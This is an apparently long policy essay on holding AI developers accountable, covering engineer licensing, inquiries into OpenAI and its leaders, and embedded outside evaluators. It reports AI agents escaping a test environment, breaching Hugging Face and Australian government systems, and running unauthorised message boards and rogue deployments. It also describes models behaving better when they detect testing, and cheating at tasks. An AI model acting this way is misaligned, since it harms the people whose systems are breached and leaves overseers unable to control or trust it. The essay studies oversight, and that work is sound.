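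The report cites a YouGov poll of 2,202 adults in which 82 per cent agreed that professionals in high-impact AI roles should be chartered or registered. BCS commissioned the poll and would like the government to use the BCS register. Eighty-five per cent agreed with a related question that described registration as "like doctors or lawyers", a comparison that probably made it more attractive. The poll is evidence that the public likes the idea, but it did not test whether registered professionals behave better.

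The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. NSPE says it made a narrower request in a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It asked that a licensed engineer, or someone with a suitable certificate, be responsible for protecting the public and have the authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods.

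Licensing only the person who approves an AI project would resemble how US states already treat a new bridge or building. Hundreds of people may work on the design, but only the person who authorises it for submission to the state needs a licence. This would be much easier to introduce than a licence for every developer, and it would give one person the power to stop a project. However, an engineer could get a licence by passing an exam on other subjects and know very little about AI.

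### What registers and certificates test

Britain already has a voluntary register for people who work with AI, launched by the Institute of Science and Technology (IST) in October 2023. It has three levels, which cost between £50 and £150 a year on top of the membership fee. The lowest level typically requires a school-leaving qualification and a year of relevant experience, and the highest typically requires a master's-level qualification and about five years. Applicants have to show that they are competent and understand ethical frameworks, and other professionals review the evidence. Those who register also commit to a code of conduct and confirm every year that they are still practising.

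An employer could use the register to check someone's experience, but it offers less assurance about character. The register is voluntary and, unlike a licensing board, cannot stop someone from working. A developer who lost their place on it could keep the same job if their employer didn't object.

Ethics is usually a small part of exam-based certificates. The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Professional Certification* requires a score of 69 per cent on a 100-minute online exam, which includes questions about realistic scenarios. The society's study guide puts ethics under the same heading as communication and financial literacy. Unless the exam sets a separate pass mark for ethics, a candidate could get every ethics question wrong and still pass.

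*The 2008 BOK mapped to the 2002 BOK*, a syllabus from the American Society for Quality, includes a test of judgement. Candidates for the society's software quality certificate had to work out the appropriate behaviour in given situations under its code of ethics. But this was only one topic in a general section of 16 questions.

An oath requires even less of engineers. Since 1925, graduating engineers in Canada have been able to attend a private ceremony where they make a solemn promise about their work and receive an iron ring. The ring reminds them of the promise but has no legal force, because licensing is separate. Sharma's title refers to the doctors' oath to do no harm, but her proposal relies on licences and tribunals, much as the Dutch bankers' oath relies on a disciplinary body.

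### Objections to a compulsory licence

Sharma's critics can object, as the ACM did, that there is no settled standard to enforce. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whose work she discusses, has considered treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but doubts that AI engineers are ready for it. Sharma replies that licensing would force them to agree on standards. A supporter of licensing software engineers made the same argument in *Communications of the ACM*. NCEES's draft *Software Engineering Practice Standards Licensure Guide* (2012) was a step in that direction, with sections on approvals, competence and the work that engineers deliver.

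Sharma uses the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders as a model. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research and testing proposals for the manual, then opened the proposals to public comment. AI engineers could not spend that long on a rule about a training method, because the method might be obsolete within a year. They could agree much sooner on a minimum standard, such as testing a system on data that was not used to train it. A board could let a government regulator decide disputed questions, such as which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

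Many economists and lawyers worry that licensing protects insiders from competition. Sharma concedes that some American licences are hard to defend. For example, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Doctors have also used their control of medical boards to limit entry to the profession. Sharma would put lay members on the AI board and have the government supervise it closely. The Supreme Court has ruled that competition law can apply to a state licensing board run by people in the trade.

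She responds to the broader charge, that licences raise barriers without improving services, by saying that critics have not proved it. But supporters of a new licence should have to show that it would help, and she relies mainly on comparisons with other professions. A board for AI engineers could also face an unusual conflict of interest. If a few large companies employed most of the leading engineers, the practitioners on the board could all come from those companies. Limiting the number of members from any one employer would help, as would barring members from voting on cases that involve their employer.

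Sharma argues that licences would weaken the large companies, because an engineer could leave with a credential that investors trusted and start a rival. That might happen, but a start-up would also have to find licensed staff, and a large company could more easily pay to train them.

Boards run by a profession also tend to discipline their members leniently. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack money and staff, and quotes a complaint that the public finds professional discipline "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated." She proposes generous funding, open proceedings and lay members who care about enforcement. She also suggests having a separate body, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting standards.

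A separate enforcer would make the examiner more independent, but it is hard to reconcile with Sharma's claim that engineers would police themselves. She wants their expertise because she thinks government is too slow and too easily influenced by industry, but she then relies on government to correct the profession's bias. Both concerns are reasonable, and a workable division might let engineers write the technical standards while the agency decides which cases to bring.

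An employer might also overrule the engineer, as the bank did when a developer pointed out that its credit model lent less to women. Sharma thinks a licence would strengthen the developer's position. A hospital can't order a doctor to see so many patients that the care becomes negligent, and a licensed engineer could likewise refuse an order that broke the profession's rules. The company would have its own reason not to give such an order if it paid for the engineer's insurance and might be sued too.

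The argument depends on how clear the rule is. If the rules required developers to disclose a known gap between men and women, the bank's developer could cite a specific rule, and any licensed replacement would have the same duty. If the rules only required fairness, the boss could find another engineer who thought the model was fair enough. A licence also doesn't by itself stop a company from dismissing an engineer who refuses an order. The engineer would need protection from retaliation, and NSPE's proposal to give a named engineer the authority to reject a project would help even more.

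The final objection is that companies would move the work abroad. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) responded to a draft of Sharma's article, saying he could see the appeal of licensing but was not sure it was feasible. Some of his readers were harsher. One asked how anyone could enforce a licence when people can download a model made anywhere in the world, and another pointed out that a licence in one country would do little about a danger to all humanity.

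Turner and Goodman argue that regulation can attract business. Britain regulates its lawyers and accountants strictly, and it still exports a great deal of their work because clients trust it. But clients who hire a lawyer want that assurance, while someone choosing a chatbot may care more about price and performance.

A country could reduce the incentive to leave by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold there, wherever its developers live. The rule would not stop people from downloading a free model from abroad, and the engineer's approval would mean little unless the company gave the engineer its records of how it had trained and tested the system.

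## Inquiries into the conduct of OpenAI and its leaders

Anyone who investigates an AI company's leaders depends on the company for records, as does an engineer who has to approve one of its products. Since 2023, six bodies have examined the conduct of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or of its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked different questions and had very different powers to obtain evidence.

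| Inquiry | Main question | Power to obtain evidence | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Should Altman stay? | Could question staff, but not outsiders | A short statement |
| The law firm WilmerHale, 2023–24 | What led to his removal? | Relied on cooperation | A summary |
| A federal court, 2024–26 | Did OpenAI's leaders betray a charity, and did Elon Musk sue in time? | Could order documents and sworn testimony | Testimony and exhibits |
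| A US Senate subcommittee, 2026 | What did OpenAI know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face? | Can issue subpoenas, but began with a letter | The letter |
| The US Federal Trade Commission, 2026 | Did AI companies treat consumers unfairly or deceive them? | Can demand documents and testimony | Little beyond the probe's existence |
| An Australian parliamentary committee, 2026 | How is AI affecting Australia? | Can summon witnesses, but not easily from abroad | Evidence from public hearings |

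### The board's decision in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge and could dismiss the chief executive. Most directors were independent and held no shares in the company.

The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. In an announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors said they had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered their work and that they no longer had confidence in him as leader. They gave no example of anything he had misstated or withheld.

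Of the six bodies, the board had the most direct power over Altman, but after it removed him, much of the company threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within a week. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, denied a popular theory about their motives, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

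OpenAI's lawyers later pointed out that the vast majority of staff had signed a letter supporting Altman's return. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted him back, but the board had complained about what he told directors in private, and few employees could have known what that was.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review. According to Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, the two directors who oversaw it were Bret Taylor, the new chair, and the economist Larry Summers. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale. Neither had taken part in Altman's removal, but both had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back.

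WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with executives and former directors. They had no power to force anyone outside the company to talk to them. OpenAI thanked "many" employees and current and former directors for cooperating but did not say whether anyone had refused.

OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board. It also found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

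That last phrase sets a low bar for Altman. If directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust, his conduct can justify removal without requiring it. The finding is therefore consistent with both boards having been right, the earlier one to dismiss him and the new one to keep him.

WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement accurately described the board's decision and reasons. This could mean merely that the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid. The summary leaves open whether they were right, which is what an outsider would most like to know, and it doesn't explain how they came to distrust him.

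The full report might answer this, but OpenAI did not publish it, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the earlier board "acted in good faith", a phrase missing from the written summary. Without the report, outsiders cannot check Taylor's account or the summary against what the lawyers wrote.

After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also elected three new directors, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline may be the most useful of these changes for later examiners, since staff can use it to record concerns before a crisis.

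WilmerHale worked for a committee of OpenAI's own board, which chose the firm, gave it access and released only a summary of its findings. Companies often commission reviews like this, and the arrangement doesn't make the findings wrong, but the review could reassure only people who already trusted Taylor and Summers.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a non-profit working for the benefit of humanity, and had enriched themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of a 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

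Unlike WilmerHale, a court can order people to hand over documents and punish them for lying under oath. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, produced hundreds of pieces of evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) mentions emails, diary entries and text messages among them.

Much of the trial was about honesty. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman's credibility was "directly at issue". The Sunday Times' *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* (2026) reports that, while questioning Altman, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. Two former directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

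The most specific allegation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified by video. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites a report in The Verge.

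WilmerHale found that the 2023 removal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Murati's testimony doesn't contradict this finding about the directors' reasons, because she was describing a conversation of her own. The public could read about her allegation only because a court had made her testify.

Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman replied that he generally recused himself when there might be a conflict, and Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with the board about these investments.

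Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when Molo challenged the word "believe" in a similar answer, Altman changed his answer to yes. Altman repeatedly said he had not seen what former colleagues had testified about him. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of attempting a "character assassination" instead of proving its claims.

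Achiam's evidence does little to rebut Murati's, because each described their own dealings with Altman. Anyone weighing the two accounts would want to know what OpenAI's lawyers advised about the safety review and when Altman heard that advice. A trial is a good place to settle such questions, but this one did not have to resolve them.

Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding commitments, while OpenAI said he had wanted control of the organisation himself. OpenAI also argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he started in 2023. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already negotiated with OpenAI over its conversion, and Engadget reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was reluctant to undo their work.

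On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim about the charity and two to bring the claim of unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury accepted OpenAI's argument that he should have known much earlier. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

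Both sides then made assertions that the jury had not ruled on. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless that court revives his claims, the case will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a commitment or Altman misled anyone.

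The public now has a lot of sworn evidence but no findings. Lawyers for two rival companies chose most of that evidence to help them win, and an impartial examiner might have looked for different evidence.

### The Senate and the Hugging Face breach

The inquiries of 2026 are mostly about what OpenAI's systems did and how its managers responded. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

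Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, used their assessment to open an investigation. He wrote to Altman on 9 September, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue, which he called reckless. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Hawley asked 16 questions. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing and requested a list of every time since its founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He gave the company until 1 October to respond.

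The assessment doesn't prove Hawley's main allegation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers looked mainly at activity between 7 and 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of it. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but the assessment did not cover those earlier weeks. Internal messages from that time could show what OpenAI's staff knew. Hawley acknowledged these limits and cited them as a reason for demanding more information. He complained that OpenAI had redacted many details and that the researchers could not query the model responsible for 95 per cent of the agents' attack activity.

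Senate subcommittees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but Hawley began with a written request. An earlier request from a group of House members, led by the Democrat Greg Casar, had produced little. They had asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August, and the company supplied some of them a week late. In a follow-up letter from Casar's office, the members noted that OpenAI's reply had pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and the METR and Redwood assessments, all already public. Casar also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the evidence.

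Democratic senators Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal made separate demands. Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. In a letter, Blumenthal mentioned reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, answered that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", and called the incident a warning about the risks of more capable AI (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Mother Jones thought OpenAI was unlikely to comply with Hawley's request, but the magazine is hardly a neutral observer, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

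A subcommittee can hold hearings, publish what it learns and propose a law, but even with full cooperation it could not fine OpenAI or remove anyone from their job. Congress has passed very little legislation on AI so far.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. According to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency is looking at allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties.

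In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relies on reporting by Axios.

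The FTC's powers are much closer to a court's than to WilmerHale's, and it doesn't need a wealthy rival to bring the case. It can also compare several companies, so it may be able to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards were unusually weak or typical of the industry.

But the FTC is limited to the law it enforces. Its investigation would plainly cover a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have. A chief executive who misled only his own directors would probably not have deceived consumers, so the investigation might not cover the 2023 dispute.

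The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests result in hacks. He also sits on a White House task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as seemingly more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. Critics could therefore accuse Ferguson of prejudging the companies or of being too close to them. A published decision with reasons would help people judge whether either accusation was true.

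Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's demands became public, claiming that the company had violated consumer protection laws. They may get a court ruling before the FTC does.

### The Australian hearing

Australia's parliament created a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026, according to a campaign page by GetUp. Its inquiry was not set up to investigate OpenAI. A month later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached several government websites. One agent had got into a private portal of statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system.

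The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the agent accessed the data on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of this in August. The company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation and reached no personal health records.

Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. He said the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before contacting those affected, and conceded it should have told them much sooner. Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

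That admission helps explain why apologies came before any official finding. The government had to rely on OpenAI to learn there was something to investigate. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity dating back to November 2025, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Kwon said it had found no further cases involving Australian websites. The committee had no obvious way to check this, although the government was reviewing its own computer systems and considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

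Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support a legal duty to disclose such incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and that Kwon credited this to new monitoring. If so, the company's conduct had begun to change before the committee made any findings. A disclosure law with penalties would make such conduct depend less on who is in charge.

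### Who answers for a decision

An inquiry gathers evidence that the Defining Issues Test does not, such as what a person wrote at the time and what colleagues remember. But an inquiry starts after something has gone wrong. The Australian hearing took place 110 days after the agent reached the Medicare data, and Musk's claims failed because he had waited too long.

It is also hard to tell whether any of these inquiries predicted later conduct. WilmerHale examined a loss of trust between Altman and his directors, and the new board declared full confidence in Altman in March 2024. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but this neither confirms nor refutes WilmerHale's conclusions, because the firm had not examined the company's ability to control AI agents. A forecast about one chief executive would be difficult to test in any case.

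Some of the unanswered questions are about people much less famous than Altman. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, Kwon said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation", but he didn't identify them. Hawley's question about why the tests continued could get a similar reply, since several teams may each have seen part of the problem. If OpenAI had recorded who was responsible for its tests, as British banks record what each senior manager is responsible for, an investigator could have asked one person what they knew, what they did about it and whom they told.

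## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Third-party evaluators can examine an AI company's work before anything goes wrong, which courts and Senate subcommittees seldom do. Most are small non-profits that test AI systems with their developers' cooperation. As CNBC (2026) reported in October, they worked in relative obscurity until late summer. Then details of the Hugging Face attack came out, and Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House and the state of California all called for more of their work.

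### What evaluators check

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes three kinds of evaluation. Some measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The rest assess a company's safety protocols. If a model is good at hacking, the company might make it refuse such requests from the public. If the model lies, the company might disclose it or delay the release. In both cases, the evaluator doesn't need to learn anything about the people who trained the model.

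Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before the public gets it. The Hugging Face attack arose during development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against the people who train them, adds that the risk often depends as much on the company's procedures and norms as on the model, for example on how staff respond when a monitor flags something odd.

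The tests are also getting less reliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better then. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more positive, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

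METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has examined companies' internal affairs most closely. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about the agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not make them very robust. METR applied the quoted phrase, which comes from criminal investigations, to the agents and not to their developers.

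### How close this comes to developers' ethics

Evaluators come closest to testing developers' ethics when they check whether a company's statements about itself are true. METR's *Featured Research* lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models, and a test of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. A review like this can establish that a company overstated how safe it was, but finding out whether the person who wrote the statement knew it was overstated would take a different kind of inquiry.

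Evaluators can also check what a company disclosed about an incident. METR and Redwood did some of this after the Hugging Face attack, but they did not settle when OpenAI first learned of the attack, which matters more than almost anything else for judging the developers' conduct.

Whether staff can raise concerns gets the least attention. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommend that audits look at the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An auditor who followed this advice might ask who can delay a launch and what happened to the last person who did. Few evaluators currently have the access needed to answer those questions.

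### Pledges and laws in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. He also pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with much the same access as an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, saying its evaluators would have "employee-like access".

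Within days, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures is for companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is a page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, so a company could plausibly comply by hiring a friendly consultant for a week.

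State laws go further. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators, and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems and whether it should define an adequate audit.

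According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July will require frontier AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting on 1 January 2028. So each company will still choose and hire its own auditor. The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation, though companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time.

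None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with a strong technical reputation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify that the final version of its safeguards worked. OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until the institute could verify them.

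### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo, the research non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table summarises their tasks and some of the limits on their work.

| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access to staff whom OpenAI approves |
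| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, to find and fix faults | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

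ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. This is far more access than evaluators used to get when they tested a finished model. METR may also set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

Critics still thought it fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. With that access, an outsider might learn, for example, that engineers had argued about a strange result for a week before anyone told a manager.

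Apollo's researchers can talk to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, the researchers must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because the data looks bad.

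Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The lawsuit by Mother Jones' parent organisation matters little here, because the criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more sympathetic to OpenAI but reaches a similar verdict. He praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

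I think the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept that pledge so far. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not consider that normal access. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents it as a beginning, with protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

### How much assurance an audit gives

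Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has proposed a scale for comparing arrangements like these. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, and published *Frontier AI Auditing* with several dozen co-authors. The paper argues that an audit is credible only if the auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information.

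The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the lowest and highest. Level 1 is roughly what the industry had at the start of 2026, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 is "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for countries to base an international agreement on.

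The scale is useful because readers learn very little from the word "audited" alone. At Level 1, an evaluator might question a finished model for a few days and have to take the company's word for everything else. Two governments that had agreed to limit a dangerous kind of training would need much more than that, since each would expect the other to cheat if it could. OpenAI's pilot seems to go beyond Level 1, because the assessors can examine training as well as the finished product. But it is far from Level 4, because a company that selects the training run, the documents and the staff could keep an assessor away from what it most wanted to hide.

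Brundage thinks companies might accept better audits even without a law. A large business that depends on an AI model could refuse to buy an unaudited one, and an insurer could require an audit before writing a policy. Both would care mostly about their own losses, so they might not pay for an audit of harms that fall on other people.

### Who pays

METR is more financially independent of AI companies than most evaluators. It says it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, and it does not accept payment for its evaluations generally. It can afford this because of large donations. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

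But METR does accept free use of companies' products and access to models the public can't use. In one report it acknowledged that these "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in that evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should still bear these possible conflicts of interest in mind.

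Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. An alarming finding by an Accenture evaluator would make it harder for colleagues to promote those tools. Anthropic said it was funding the evaluations because they were urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from governments or a common pool.

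Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is still closer to a contractor than an auditor, because its main readers are researchers at a company that reportedly wanted to buy it.

Pooled funding would remove the most obvious pressure on evaluators, the risk of losing income if they criticise a company. Every AI company would pay into a fund, and an outside body would choose the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours a similar arrangement. However, the companies would still decide what evaluators could see unless a law set the terms of access.

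### Who grants access

Time is one of the easiest things for a company to restrict. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its evaluation to fit, then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common.

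The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also began with too little time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and the researchers planned two days on site, which became six over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they would not have had it if they had stopped after two days. Even with six days, they had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or left out important details.

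Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says that companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

### Who may publish

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed to "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might give trade secrets to a rival. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

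Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. The rule for new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge, since a company that can withhold approval has editorial control. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve whole reports, would redact only confidential information, and would let evaluators disclose major redactions.

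An evaluator who publishes a company's secret training method could harm the company without making anyone safer. But facts about risk are often trade secrets too. If a company rewards its agents in a way that teaches them to cheat, the details of the reward are commercially valuable, and outsiders need them to understand the danger.

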